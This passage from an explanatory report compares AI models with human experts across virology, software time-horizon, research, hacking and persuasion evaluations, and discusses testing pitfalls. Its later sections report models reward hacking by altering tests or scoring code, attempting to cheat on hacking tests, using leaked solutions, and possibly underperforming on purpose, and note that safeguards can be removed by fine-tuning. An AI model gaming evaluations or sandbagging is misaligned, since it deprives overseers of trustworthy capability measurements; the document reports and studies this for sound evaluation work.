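| A typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

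Models made no significant difference to the main outcome, but the whole trial had only nine successes, and two more in the first group would have put it ahead. The interval runs from a quarter of the success rate without models to more than two and a half times that rate, so the result is compatible with models hindering participants, having no effect or helping substantially.

The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at the success rates that occurred. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the central tasks, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that the model had no effect.

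The other results lean towards a modest benefit. Compared with the internet group, people with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps more often. Hong and colleagues designed the analysis in the last row of the table after seeing how few people had finished. It gives an 86% probability that models help on a typical task of this kind, and suggests that an improvement of more than 2.6-fold is unlikely. This is reasonable evidence for some help, though the late choice of analysis and its assumptions about how the tasks relate to one another weaken it.

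The same generation of models had scored twice as high as the experts on the virology test. Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why that did not carry over to laboratory work. Experts wrote the test questions in technical language and included the important details, while a novice has to notice what matters, ask about it and recognise a bad answer. Novices may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, although the models could read them, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. But people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have changed the result.

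Some failures came from the models, which often suggested the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong chemicals to join them. People with models ordered their materials sooner than the internet group but chose the right ones about as often. Hong and colleagues did not include a group of experts, so the trial measures how much models help novices but not how far those novices were from professional performance. They also divided the work into separate tasks and supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which made the work easier than starting from nothing.

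These results describe the models of mid-2025. The best score on the virology test has since risen from o3's 0.44 to about 0.59, and newer models are much better at carrying out long tasks on their own. They also appear to help people more. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a virology uplift trial in which participants with that model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those with the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 without a model to 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent. The laboratory trial is good evidence that a high test score can overstate what novices achieve, but it can't set a limit on what they could do with the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues caution against using it to estimate the worst case.

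## Expert baselines in hacking, AI research and persuasion tests

Some tests measure people by how long they take rather than by how many answers they get right. The best known come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how screenshots of the paper's graph spread online, often as a sign that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. Whether the graph supports that reading depends partly on whose working times it uses.

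### From working times to a time horizon

METR first has skilled people attempt each task and records how long they take. The original set had 170 tasks, which took people from a few seconds to eight hours. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates each model's success rate to the human time. An S-shaped curve of this kind is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person takes to do a task, h is the model's time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, whatever the value of b. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore fails about half of the tasks that take people two hours. The horizon is measured in human time, not the model's working time, and the model may take only minutes on the tasks it solves.

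The horizon is measured in the time people take to finish tasks, so slower people make it longer. Suppose that b is 1 and two groups attempt the same tasks. The newcomers have never seen the code, while the maintainers work on it every day and finish five times as fast.

| Newcomers' time | Maintainers' time | Model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 67% |
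| 1 hour | 12 minutes | 50% |
| 2 hours | 24 minutes | 33% |
| 4 hours | 48 minutes | 20% |

The model has a horizon of one hour on the newcomers' times and 12 minutes on the maintainers', with exactly the same successes.

The real gap can be larger. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with maintainers on problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A factor of 18 would shrink a one-hour horizon to just over three minutes.

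METR responds that the horizon describes newcomers. Its guide to the method, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor with little or no background could finish in two hours. Newcomers are a fair comparison for the model, which also starts without knowing the project, but the wrong one for an employer who wants to know whether a model could replace the person who has maintained the code for years. The factor of 5 to 18 probably overstates the problem for METR's own test, though, because most of its tasks are self-contained and give an insider less of an advantage.

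### Failed attempts and estimated times

The people METR times are much better qualified for their tasks than DeepMind's Atari tester was. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The software engineers have more experience than the other two groups, so the human times in machine learning and cybersecurity may be slower relative to those fields' best practitioners.

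People paid a fixed hourly rate have no reason to hurry, which would lengthen the human times and make the models look better. METR paid extra for speed or success, which reduces this problem but may also encourage people to give up on tasks that look long. According to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the same idea to a different set of tasks, some of METR's baseliners could use AI tools. Any help they got would have shortened the human times and therefore the models' time horizons.

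The usual calculation of a task's length counts only successful attempts. Suppose five people try a task. Three finish, in two, three and four hours, and the other two give up after six. The successful attempts average three hours, but counting the other two as at least six hours each raises the average to at least 4.2. A model that solves the task is therefore credited with a three-hour task, even though a typical member of the group would have needed longer or might never have finished.

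In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to account for failed human attempts and found that they rose by 28% to 47%. A ten-hour horizon would become roughly 13 to 15 hours. Not accounting for these failures makes models look weaker than they are. The effect is large, though smaller than the gap between newcomers and maintainers.

No human completed some of the tasks, so METR had to estimate how long they would take a person. This happens more often with long tasks, which also determine the horizons of the strongest models. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the latest estimates had become much noisier, partly for this reason and partly because the set contained few very long tasks. Cotra gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66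 hours.

METR (2026) had already revised the test in January 2026, increasing the number of tasks estimated to take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The added tasks answered complaints that the test had too few long ones, but they also require more human times to be measured or estimated.

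### Why a wrong level can leave the growth rate right

If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the horizons are wrong by that factor too, but they still grow at the same rate. Let h₁ and h₂ be the horizons of an older and a newer model, and let c be the correction. Then

corrected growth = (c × h₂) / (c × h₁) = h₂ / h₁

If all the baseliners took twice as long as they should have, for example, horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours become 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 hours. The horizon still doubles at every step, so the line on a logarithmic graph moves down without changing its slope.

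ErnestScribbler's results fit this pattern. An error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The results therefore support the claim that horizons are growing fast more strongly than the claim that AI can do a given job once it reaches a particular horizon.

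This protection fails if the error depends on the length of the task. Suppose that horizons appear to grow from 1 hour to 16 in 14.4 months, which is four doublings at 3.6 months each. If the human times are correct for one-hour tasks but twice as long as they should be for 16-hour tasks, the real growth is from 1 hour to 8, which is three doublings at 4.8 months each.

Human baselines could also understate AI progress. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, though this can't be checked with METR's public data. If so, their speed would make the long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical baseliner, and horizons would be growing faster than the graph shows.

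Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to question how well the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This weakens comparisons between the years when models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range and the years since, but today's best models are well past it.

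A more basic objection is that test tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. The horizons projected from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which would affect the trend as well as the level. The comparison is rough because it relies on projections from a general capability index and each company used its own method to measure its work. It is better evidence that skill on tests carries over imperfectly to office work than that METR timed its baseliners wrongly.

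### When the people can no longer keep up

METR's November 2026 paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reports that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. If the 27-hour estimate is off by as much as ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, but even 12 hours would be a very large rise.

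The rest of the title is "and are getting harder to measure", and the human side is one reason. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. To find tasks that still separate the models, researchers need problems that take people days, and timing people for days is expensive. Two attempts at each of 50 new tasks of 32 hours would take

50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours

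of specialist work, which could easily cost over a million dollars. Even then, two attempts per task would say little about how much people differ. The temptation is to estimate the times instead, which saves the money but removes the measured human from the comparison.

Some tasks have no answer that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time a person spends is a poor measure for such tasks, because someone could spend a week on a bad research idea. Comparing models with people requires expert judges and, for the test designs, an estimate of how many human proposals the same judges would call useful.

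### TasteVal and the best of several experts

Another way to measure research skill is to give experts and models the same resources and compare their progress. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this with eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the text to train a language model on. To test judgement about experiments separately from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn had the experts and models only propose experiments and interpret the results. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran the experiments for everyone.

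Each attempt could use one high-end graphics processor, an Nvidia H100, for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had done research directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

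The main measure is how much computing time a model saves. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a result and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

The rule for calculating the multiplier enlarges the winner's lead because it treats the side with the lower final score as having needed all 40 hours to reach it. Suppose an expert reaches a final score after 25 hours, while a model reaches that score after 20 hours and then passes it. The multiplier is 40 / 20 = 2, although the model reached the expert's score only 1.25 times as fast. Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the newest models, including Opus 5.5, against Claude Opus 5.0 and then converted the results to the expert scale.

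Their second, simpler measure resembles the Atari formula. A deliberately weak solution counts as 0 and the best expert's final score counts as 1, however long it took to reach. Opus 5.5 scored 1.14 on this scale, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.31, so it slightly outperformed the best experts while using much less computing. Progress also looks faster or slower depending on the measure. The computing multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, while the final-score measure has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023.

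Comparing a model with the best of several experts is stricter than comparing it with their average. Suppose three experts score 40, 55 and 70 on a problem and a model scores 60. The model scores above their average of 55 but below the best of them. The expected best score also rises with the number of experts who try, just as it does with the number of training runs. If experts' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the expected best score is 117 with three experts and 139 with 24.

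TasteVal had 24 experts but an average of only three per problem, so its human reference is closer to a best of three than a best of 24. Jaffe and Sherburn averaged each model's results over six runs instead of selecting the best one. The comparison is therefore between a model's typical run and the best of a few human attempts, which makes Opus 5.5's lead more convincing.

The result still does not show how the model compares with the best researchers in the world, because the baseline is the best score among only three capable people. Different people set that score on different problems, so any single participant may not have matched the baseline overall. The experts also worked without AI advice, so the result does not show that Opus 5.5 designs experiments better than a researcher who can consult it.

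The tasks also suited the models in some respects, since they gave quick, reliable feedback on every solution, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had also seen their scores, so 0.54 is a lower bound on how the model would compare with people under the same conditions. Experts were also better at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation.

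Jaffe and Sherburn had 540 model solutions classified, and every component in them already existed in the literature. The same was true of the experts' final solutions. TasteVal is strong evidence that the best model can outdo good specialists at improving a solution to a given problem, but it does not test whether the model also chooses better problems.

### Competitions and professionals in hacking tests

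Human results in hacking are easy to find because people compete at it. In capture-the-flag competitions, teams solve security puzzles and prove it by submitting a hidden piece of text. Organisers often record how long the first team took to solve each puzzle. Cybench, a benchmark released in 2024, took 40 tasks from such competitions and used these first-solve times, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours, to measure difficulty.

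A first-solve time is the time of the fastest team among all those that entered, so a model that matches it on a popular puzzle has done something impressive. But first-solve times are a poor substitute for the working times METR collects, because the clock normally starts when the organisers release the puzzle, not when the team begins work on it. If a team of five spends three hours on other puzzles and then solves this one in an hour, the recorded time is four hours, although the solution took one hour and at most five person-hours of work. Two equally difficult puzzles can also have very different times because one attracted stronger teams.

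Team rankings have a different weakness, which is that anyone can enter. Suppose an AI system finishes 100th of 1,000 teams. That puts it in the top 10%, but if 800 teams solved one easy puzzle and left, it is only in the middle of the 200 that kept trying. Because a ranking can overstate or understate performance, a useful report also gives the number of active teams and the leaders' scores.

Tests against working professionals make it clearer who the AI is being compared with. In 2025, a Stanford-led team had ten security professionals and an AI agent called ARTEMIS look for weaknesses in the same university network, with permission. ARTEMIS finished second overall. The full ranking shows both that one professional beat ARTEMIS and that it outperformed the other nine, which a comparison with only the average human score or only the winner would not.

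Ten people are too few to place an agent precisely among professionals, and the result is a year old in a field where models have improved quickly. But both sides worked on the same real system, so the comparison is more relevant to an employer or a defender than a ranking on puzzles. Competition results still help show whether a model can solve problems that only the strongest teams solve quickly.

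### Debaters and canvassers

Claims of superhuman persuasion have often rested on tests against weak opponents. *This House Debates AI* criticises earlier research for this and tests the language model Llama 3.1 against 20 experienced debaters. Llama won 51.2% of 100 debates and came sixth of the 21 participants. Comparing it only with the average debater would have made it look slightly stronger than its human opponents, although five of them had higher average scores.

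A much larger study, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions, deliberately looked for stronger human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reported experiments in which participants discussed a political issue in writing with either an AI model or a human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

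| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues sent a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
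| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues they expected to argue best. The top performers in each expert group could win up to £1,000, and debaters also earned more in each conversation the closer their effect came to the AI's. The second group came from a tournament that began with 1,154 people.

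In the table, the AI's advantage over ordinary online workers is 8.2 points, nearly 80% larger than its advantage over the debaters. A study that tested only the online workers would have correctly found the AI more persuasive but exaggerated its lead over skilled people.

After coaching, the debaters' average effect rose by only one point, which could be chance. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how well each of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any stage. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's. These estimates are uncertain because many people had only a handful of conversations, but there were no more signs of humans beating the AI than chance alone would produce.

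The test conditions did give the AI one large advantage in speed and length. It wrote 294 words per message on average and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters, with an interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead. No comparable test held the Atari agents to human reaction times.

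The tie changes what the study shows about skill but does little to reduce the practical concern, because AI systems can write as fast as the unrestricted models did. A test of whether AI persuades people better in online chats should therefore leave the speed limit off, and a test of whether it argues better should keep it on. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, while the slowed models made about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

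Hackenburg and colleagues then tested behaviour as well as opinion. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years tried to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and worked for a cause they knew well, so low pay or an unfamiliar subject is unlikely to explain the gap.

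The written format better explains at least part of the AI's lead. Debating and canvassing are mainly spoken skills, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. The study therefore does not show that AI would beat a canvasser in a doorstep conversation, or a friend the listener already trusts. Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its lead over human persuaders was 1.5 points. After about four and a half months, neither the AI's nor the humans' effect on donations was still detectable.

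### Which tests have a strong human reference

The Atari claims lacked a baseline of people who were demonstrably good at the task and had time to prepare. The persuasion study has the strongest such baseline, because it selected people for skill in several ways, paid them to win and let the best of them practise. TasteVal also recruited specialists and prepared them. Its baseline is harder to beat because it uses the best result from several people, but with about three people per problem, it still falls far short of the world-record baseline used for Atari games.

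METR's professionals are a good reference for competent newcomers to a project, but METR did not intend them to represent the best engineers or people who know the project well. Some of the human times for the longest tasks are estimates, so a 27-hour horizon rests on less direct human evidence than a one-hour horizon did. In hacking, first-solve times can come from stronger people than any of these tests recruited, but those people often worked under conditions too different from the model's for a direct comparison.

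## Attempts, tools and test flaws on the machine's side

The same model can score above or below a fixed baseline from human experts depending on how many attempts it gets, how long each attempt can run, which tools it has and what the scoring program accepts as correct. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, these choices can determine whether a model looks safe to release.

### Repeated attempts

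Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on one attempt has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. An expert who solves the task half the time is well ahead of this model if each gets one attempt, but well behind if the model gets ten and the expert gets one.

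The formula works for a single task but not for the average score on a whole test. If a model solves half the tasks 40% of the time and can never solve the others, it averages 20% with one attempt but only about 50% with ten. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on 500 tasks that involve repairing real software faults. One agent averaged 34.4% on a single attempt. From that average, the formula would predict that the agent solves 88% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but it solved only 52.9%. It solved 15.5% of the tasks on all five attempts, compared with the 0.5% expected if it had a 34.4% chance on every task.

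Success over thousands of attempts is even harder to estimate. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards often fail on a single attempt but can be almost certain to work at least once given enough attempts. Running that many attempts can be too expensive, so researchers have to extrapolate from fewer.

Pass@k is the right measure for an attacker who can retry cheaply and recognise success. Someone breaking into a computer system usually knows when an attempt has worked. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK AI Security Institute, puts the average cost of a long run on a hacking task at about $10. If 5% of such runs succeed, an attacker needs 20 runs on average, costing about $200 in total.

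Models gain much more from repeated attempts when they are told whether each answer is correct. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit answers repeatedly and, in half of the runs, gave them this feedback. On the very difficult questions of *Humanity's Last Exam*, resubmitting added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without it. Even the smaller gain overstates what a user would get, because the researchers counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, and a user without an answer key would not know which one to choose.

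Pass@k is misleading when failures are costly. If an attacker faces a probability d of getting caught after each failure, the chance of ever succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and each failure has a 30% chance of ending the attack, the attacker's overall chance of success is at most about 45%, however many attempts they are willing to make. In a laboratory, a failed attempt can use up weeks and materials, and a novice may not find out which step went wrong.

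Failures that nobody notices are a problem in ordinary work too, where a user may rely on the first result. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents on business software, reports the share of tasks that an agent solves in all five runs instead of pass@k, because retries do not match how people would use the agents. If success required solving a task in all five runs, the agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested would score 15.5%, not 52.9%.

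A fair comparison gives people and models the same chances to succeed, and an equal number of attempts does not guarantee this. A programmer who works on a task for four hours can run the code, read the errors and fix them a dozen times before submitting it. A model that must submit its first draft has had far fewer chances, although each has made one attempt. If the model gets ten full attempts, the comparison needs ten human attempts, by one person or a group. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the number of attempts before testing and reporting results for every number up to that limit, so that nobody can stop at a favourable point.

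### Variation between runs and prompts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model, supporting software and randomness setting. Over ten runs, each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied with the randomness set to zero, because rounding differences in the computing hardware can change a word.

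In one pair of runs at the zero setting, the model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). One run then wrote "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The different wording led to different searches, and only the run that wrote "Let me check" repaired the fault. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, also used the zero setting and found that 113 of 980 tasks passed in one run and failed in another.

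Results vary less between runs on many tests of separate questions than on long agent tasks. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives the results of three runs per test, and almost 90% of these results varied by less than a point. The largest variation was on a test with 100 questions, where the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points. An early difference between runs has more time to grow in a long agent task, and luck averages out less when a test has few questions.

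Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that for coding agents with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, it takes about nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. They say most researchers do one run. A small lead over a rival model or a human baseline may therefore be luck. This kind of noise is very unlikely to explain a lead as large as o3's 22 points over the virologists.

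Scores also vary with how the prompt is written. Bjarnason and colleagues cite earlier studies in which scores shifted substantially after changes that preserved the meaning, such as different spacing, punctuation or order of examples. Repeating one prompt many times cannot reveal this variation.

Developers often don't report this uncertainty. Only one of the three model reports that Reed and colleagues examined gave intervals for its virology results. Some other companies had published no report for their main models, or too little about their biology and chemistry tests to assess.

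An interval can also leave out part of the uncertainty. The interval in *BC-Bench* covers variation between runs on a fixed set of tasks, but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. For an agent that scores 34.4% on 500 tasks, the standard error from that choice is about 2.1 points, more than the typical variation between runs.

### Answers seen in training or found during the test

The Brute earned high Atari scores by replaying memorised moves, and a language model can similarly repeat memorised answers if its training data included the test's questions and answers. It may then score well on the published questions but badly on new ones of the same kind. The closest equivalent to sticky actions is to write new questions or change details in the old ones, so that a memorised answer no longer works. McFadyen and colleagues warn that newer models may have trained on some of their public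 mathematics problems, which could have raised those models' scores.

A model can also find the answer during the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this "solution contamination" and searched its own test records for it in 2025. An AI reviewer flagged suspicious runs, and people confirmed the successful cases. On Cybench, the set of 40 hacking puzzles, GPT-5 solved three by finding published solutions online, and o3 solved one that way. On 498 software-repair tasks, o3 twice found a later version of the code with the fault already fixed.

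The two repair tasks add 0.4 percentage points to o3's score, too little to matter in most comparisons. One borrowed answer matters more on a small test, adding 2.5 points in a single run of 40 puzzles. CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its tests, although models tried it much more often. For example, many models tried to guess the hidden text that proves a Cybench puzzle has been solved, but none guessed correctly.

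Searching the internet is not always cheating, because a real attacker can do it too. But an old competition puzzle may have a published solution, and a score that depends on it is poor evidence that the model could exploit an undiscovered weakness in a company's network, which has no published solution.

### Scoring programs that accept wrong work

Researchers often check an agent's work with a program, which may accept work that does not solve the task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular agent tests in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Seven had faults in how they judged the result, and seven had faults in the tasks themselves.

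| Test | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline customer service | Accepts an empty reply to an impossible request | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| KernelBench, programs for graphics processors | Checks too few kinds of input | Overstated by 31 percentage points |
| WebArena, tasks on websites | Matches text too loosely | Overstated by 5.2% |
| SWE-Lancer, paid programming jobs | Does not reliably check that the job is done | An agent can score 100% without solving any task |

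An agent that did nothing on τ-bench beat a GPT-4o agent that scored 35%. Similarly, an Atari agent could beat the human tester at Tennis by never serving. Such flaws can raise a model's score without changing the human baseline, because people who try to do the task properly don't benefit from them.

Fixing flaws in a test can change scores considerably. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a hacking test, and reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. CAISI found that models passed tasks in its own version of this test without exploiting the intended software weakness.

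Some scoring faults lower the score instead. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a case in which broken checks understated performance by 28% on the web-browser section of OSWorld, a test of computer use. Zhu and colleagues mention another test where rigid assumptions about answer format lowered models' scores by 5.3%.

A fault in a test also doesn't prove that a particular model benefited from it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found 24 tasks in a set called AutoLab that agents could pass by taking shortcuts. Nineteen of these exposed hidden information or had faults in their scoring. Several agents still completed such tasks by doing the intended work. Researchers therefore have to check how an agent passed to find out whether its score is genuine.

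### Models that game the task

Human trials do not reliably uncover shortcuts, because people may never think of using them. METR had tested its tasks on people and AI agents and tried to make the tasks robust to cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that newer models still tried to raise their scores by changing the tests or scoring code, often successfully.

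AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked for this behaviour tried to break the rules of its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which measures how often the model tried to cheat, not how much its score rose. AISI reviews the records behind its published results by hand and, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated them. Asking the models is not a sufficient check, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

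Cheating had a much larger effect on METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
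| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The way cheating runs are counted changes the estimate more than 20-fold, although the human working times stay the same. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the runs removes all the data for several informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The time-horizon test alone could not show whether GPT-5.6 Sol was far beyond other leading models, so METR used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that it was not.

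### Small budgets and missing tools

Many testing choices make a model look weaker than it is. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes an "elicitation gap", in which models that fail without tools or supporting software often succeed with them. A model that could write a working program may fail if it cannot run the code to find its mistakes. Comparing its score with that of a programmer who had a computer would then understate the model's ability.

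A limit on computing can have the same effect. Evaluators often stop a model after a fixed number of tokens, even if it is still making progress. McFadyen and colleagues raised these limits on five tests and also let models submit more than one answer. The table shows the average gains across six models, in percentage points.

| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | Higher limit | Gain from the higher limit | Gain from resubmitting |
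|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repair | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench, medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap, so they cannot be added together. More computing barely helped on the two software tests because their usual limits were already high, but it also barely helped on HealthBench, even though the limit there was low. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple set of tools for all the tests, so a system built for a particular test might do better.

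A model's score also depends on how its computing budget is divided among attempts. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, one long run solved 41.7% of the questions on average, while ten runs, each with a tenth of the budget, solved 60.6% at least once. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and some of the newest models did worse with ten short runs. A protocol that gives one model its highest score can therefore lower another's.

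The largest measured effects come from hacking tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The time horizon here is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. In one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model could finish with fewer than 30 million tokens.

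The low token limit also hid some of the progress between models, because newer ones make better use of extra computing. For models released over the past year, the estimated trend was about 60% steeper with the higher limit, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.8 months to 3 months. Unlike a uniform error in the human times, a token limit makes growth look slower because it holds back the strongest models most.

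People usually get much more generous conditions than models. The $10 that AISI spent on an average long run would pay for six minutes of an expert's time at $100 an hour. If evaluators give people eight hours but stop the model earlier to save money, the model may fail only because it ran out of budget.

### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

A model can also score badly because it refuses to answer. Suppose it refuses 40% of the questions in a biology test and gets half of the others right. It scores 30%, but if the refused questions are as hard as the rest, it would score 50% by answering them all. If experts average 40%, the refusals put the model below the human baseline instead of above it.

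The lower score can be a fair measure of what the public version will provide, but not of what someone could get after removing its safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that anyone with direct access to a model can easily remove its current safeguards by training it further. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that reporting only results with safeguards in place can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if users got around them. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to both the final model and a version without some of its restrictions.

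A model might also fail on purpose. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) warns that capable models may hold back on tests, and describes better monitoring for it. Deliberate failure is hard to measure because a deliberate wrong answer can look exactly like a real mistake. Further training on similar tasks can help, since a large and sudden improvement would suggest that the model already had the ability. If nothing improves, that is some evidence of a real limit, but the evaluators may have used the wrong training.

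The possibility of hidden ability is not evidence that a particular model has it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that the limits of testing in general "do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists". Evaluators still need to say how hard they tried to find hidden abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes matching a motivated attacker's effort, but accepts that this leaves no clear stopping point because further improvement is always possible.

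### The costs of overstating and understating danger

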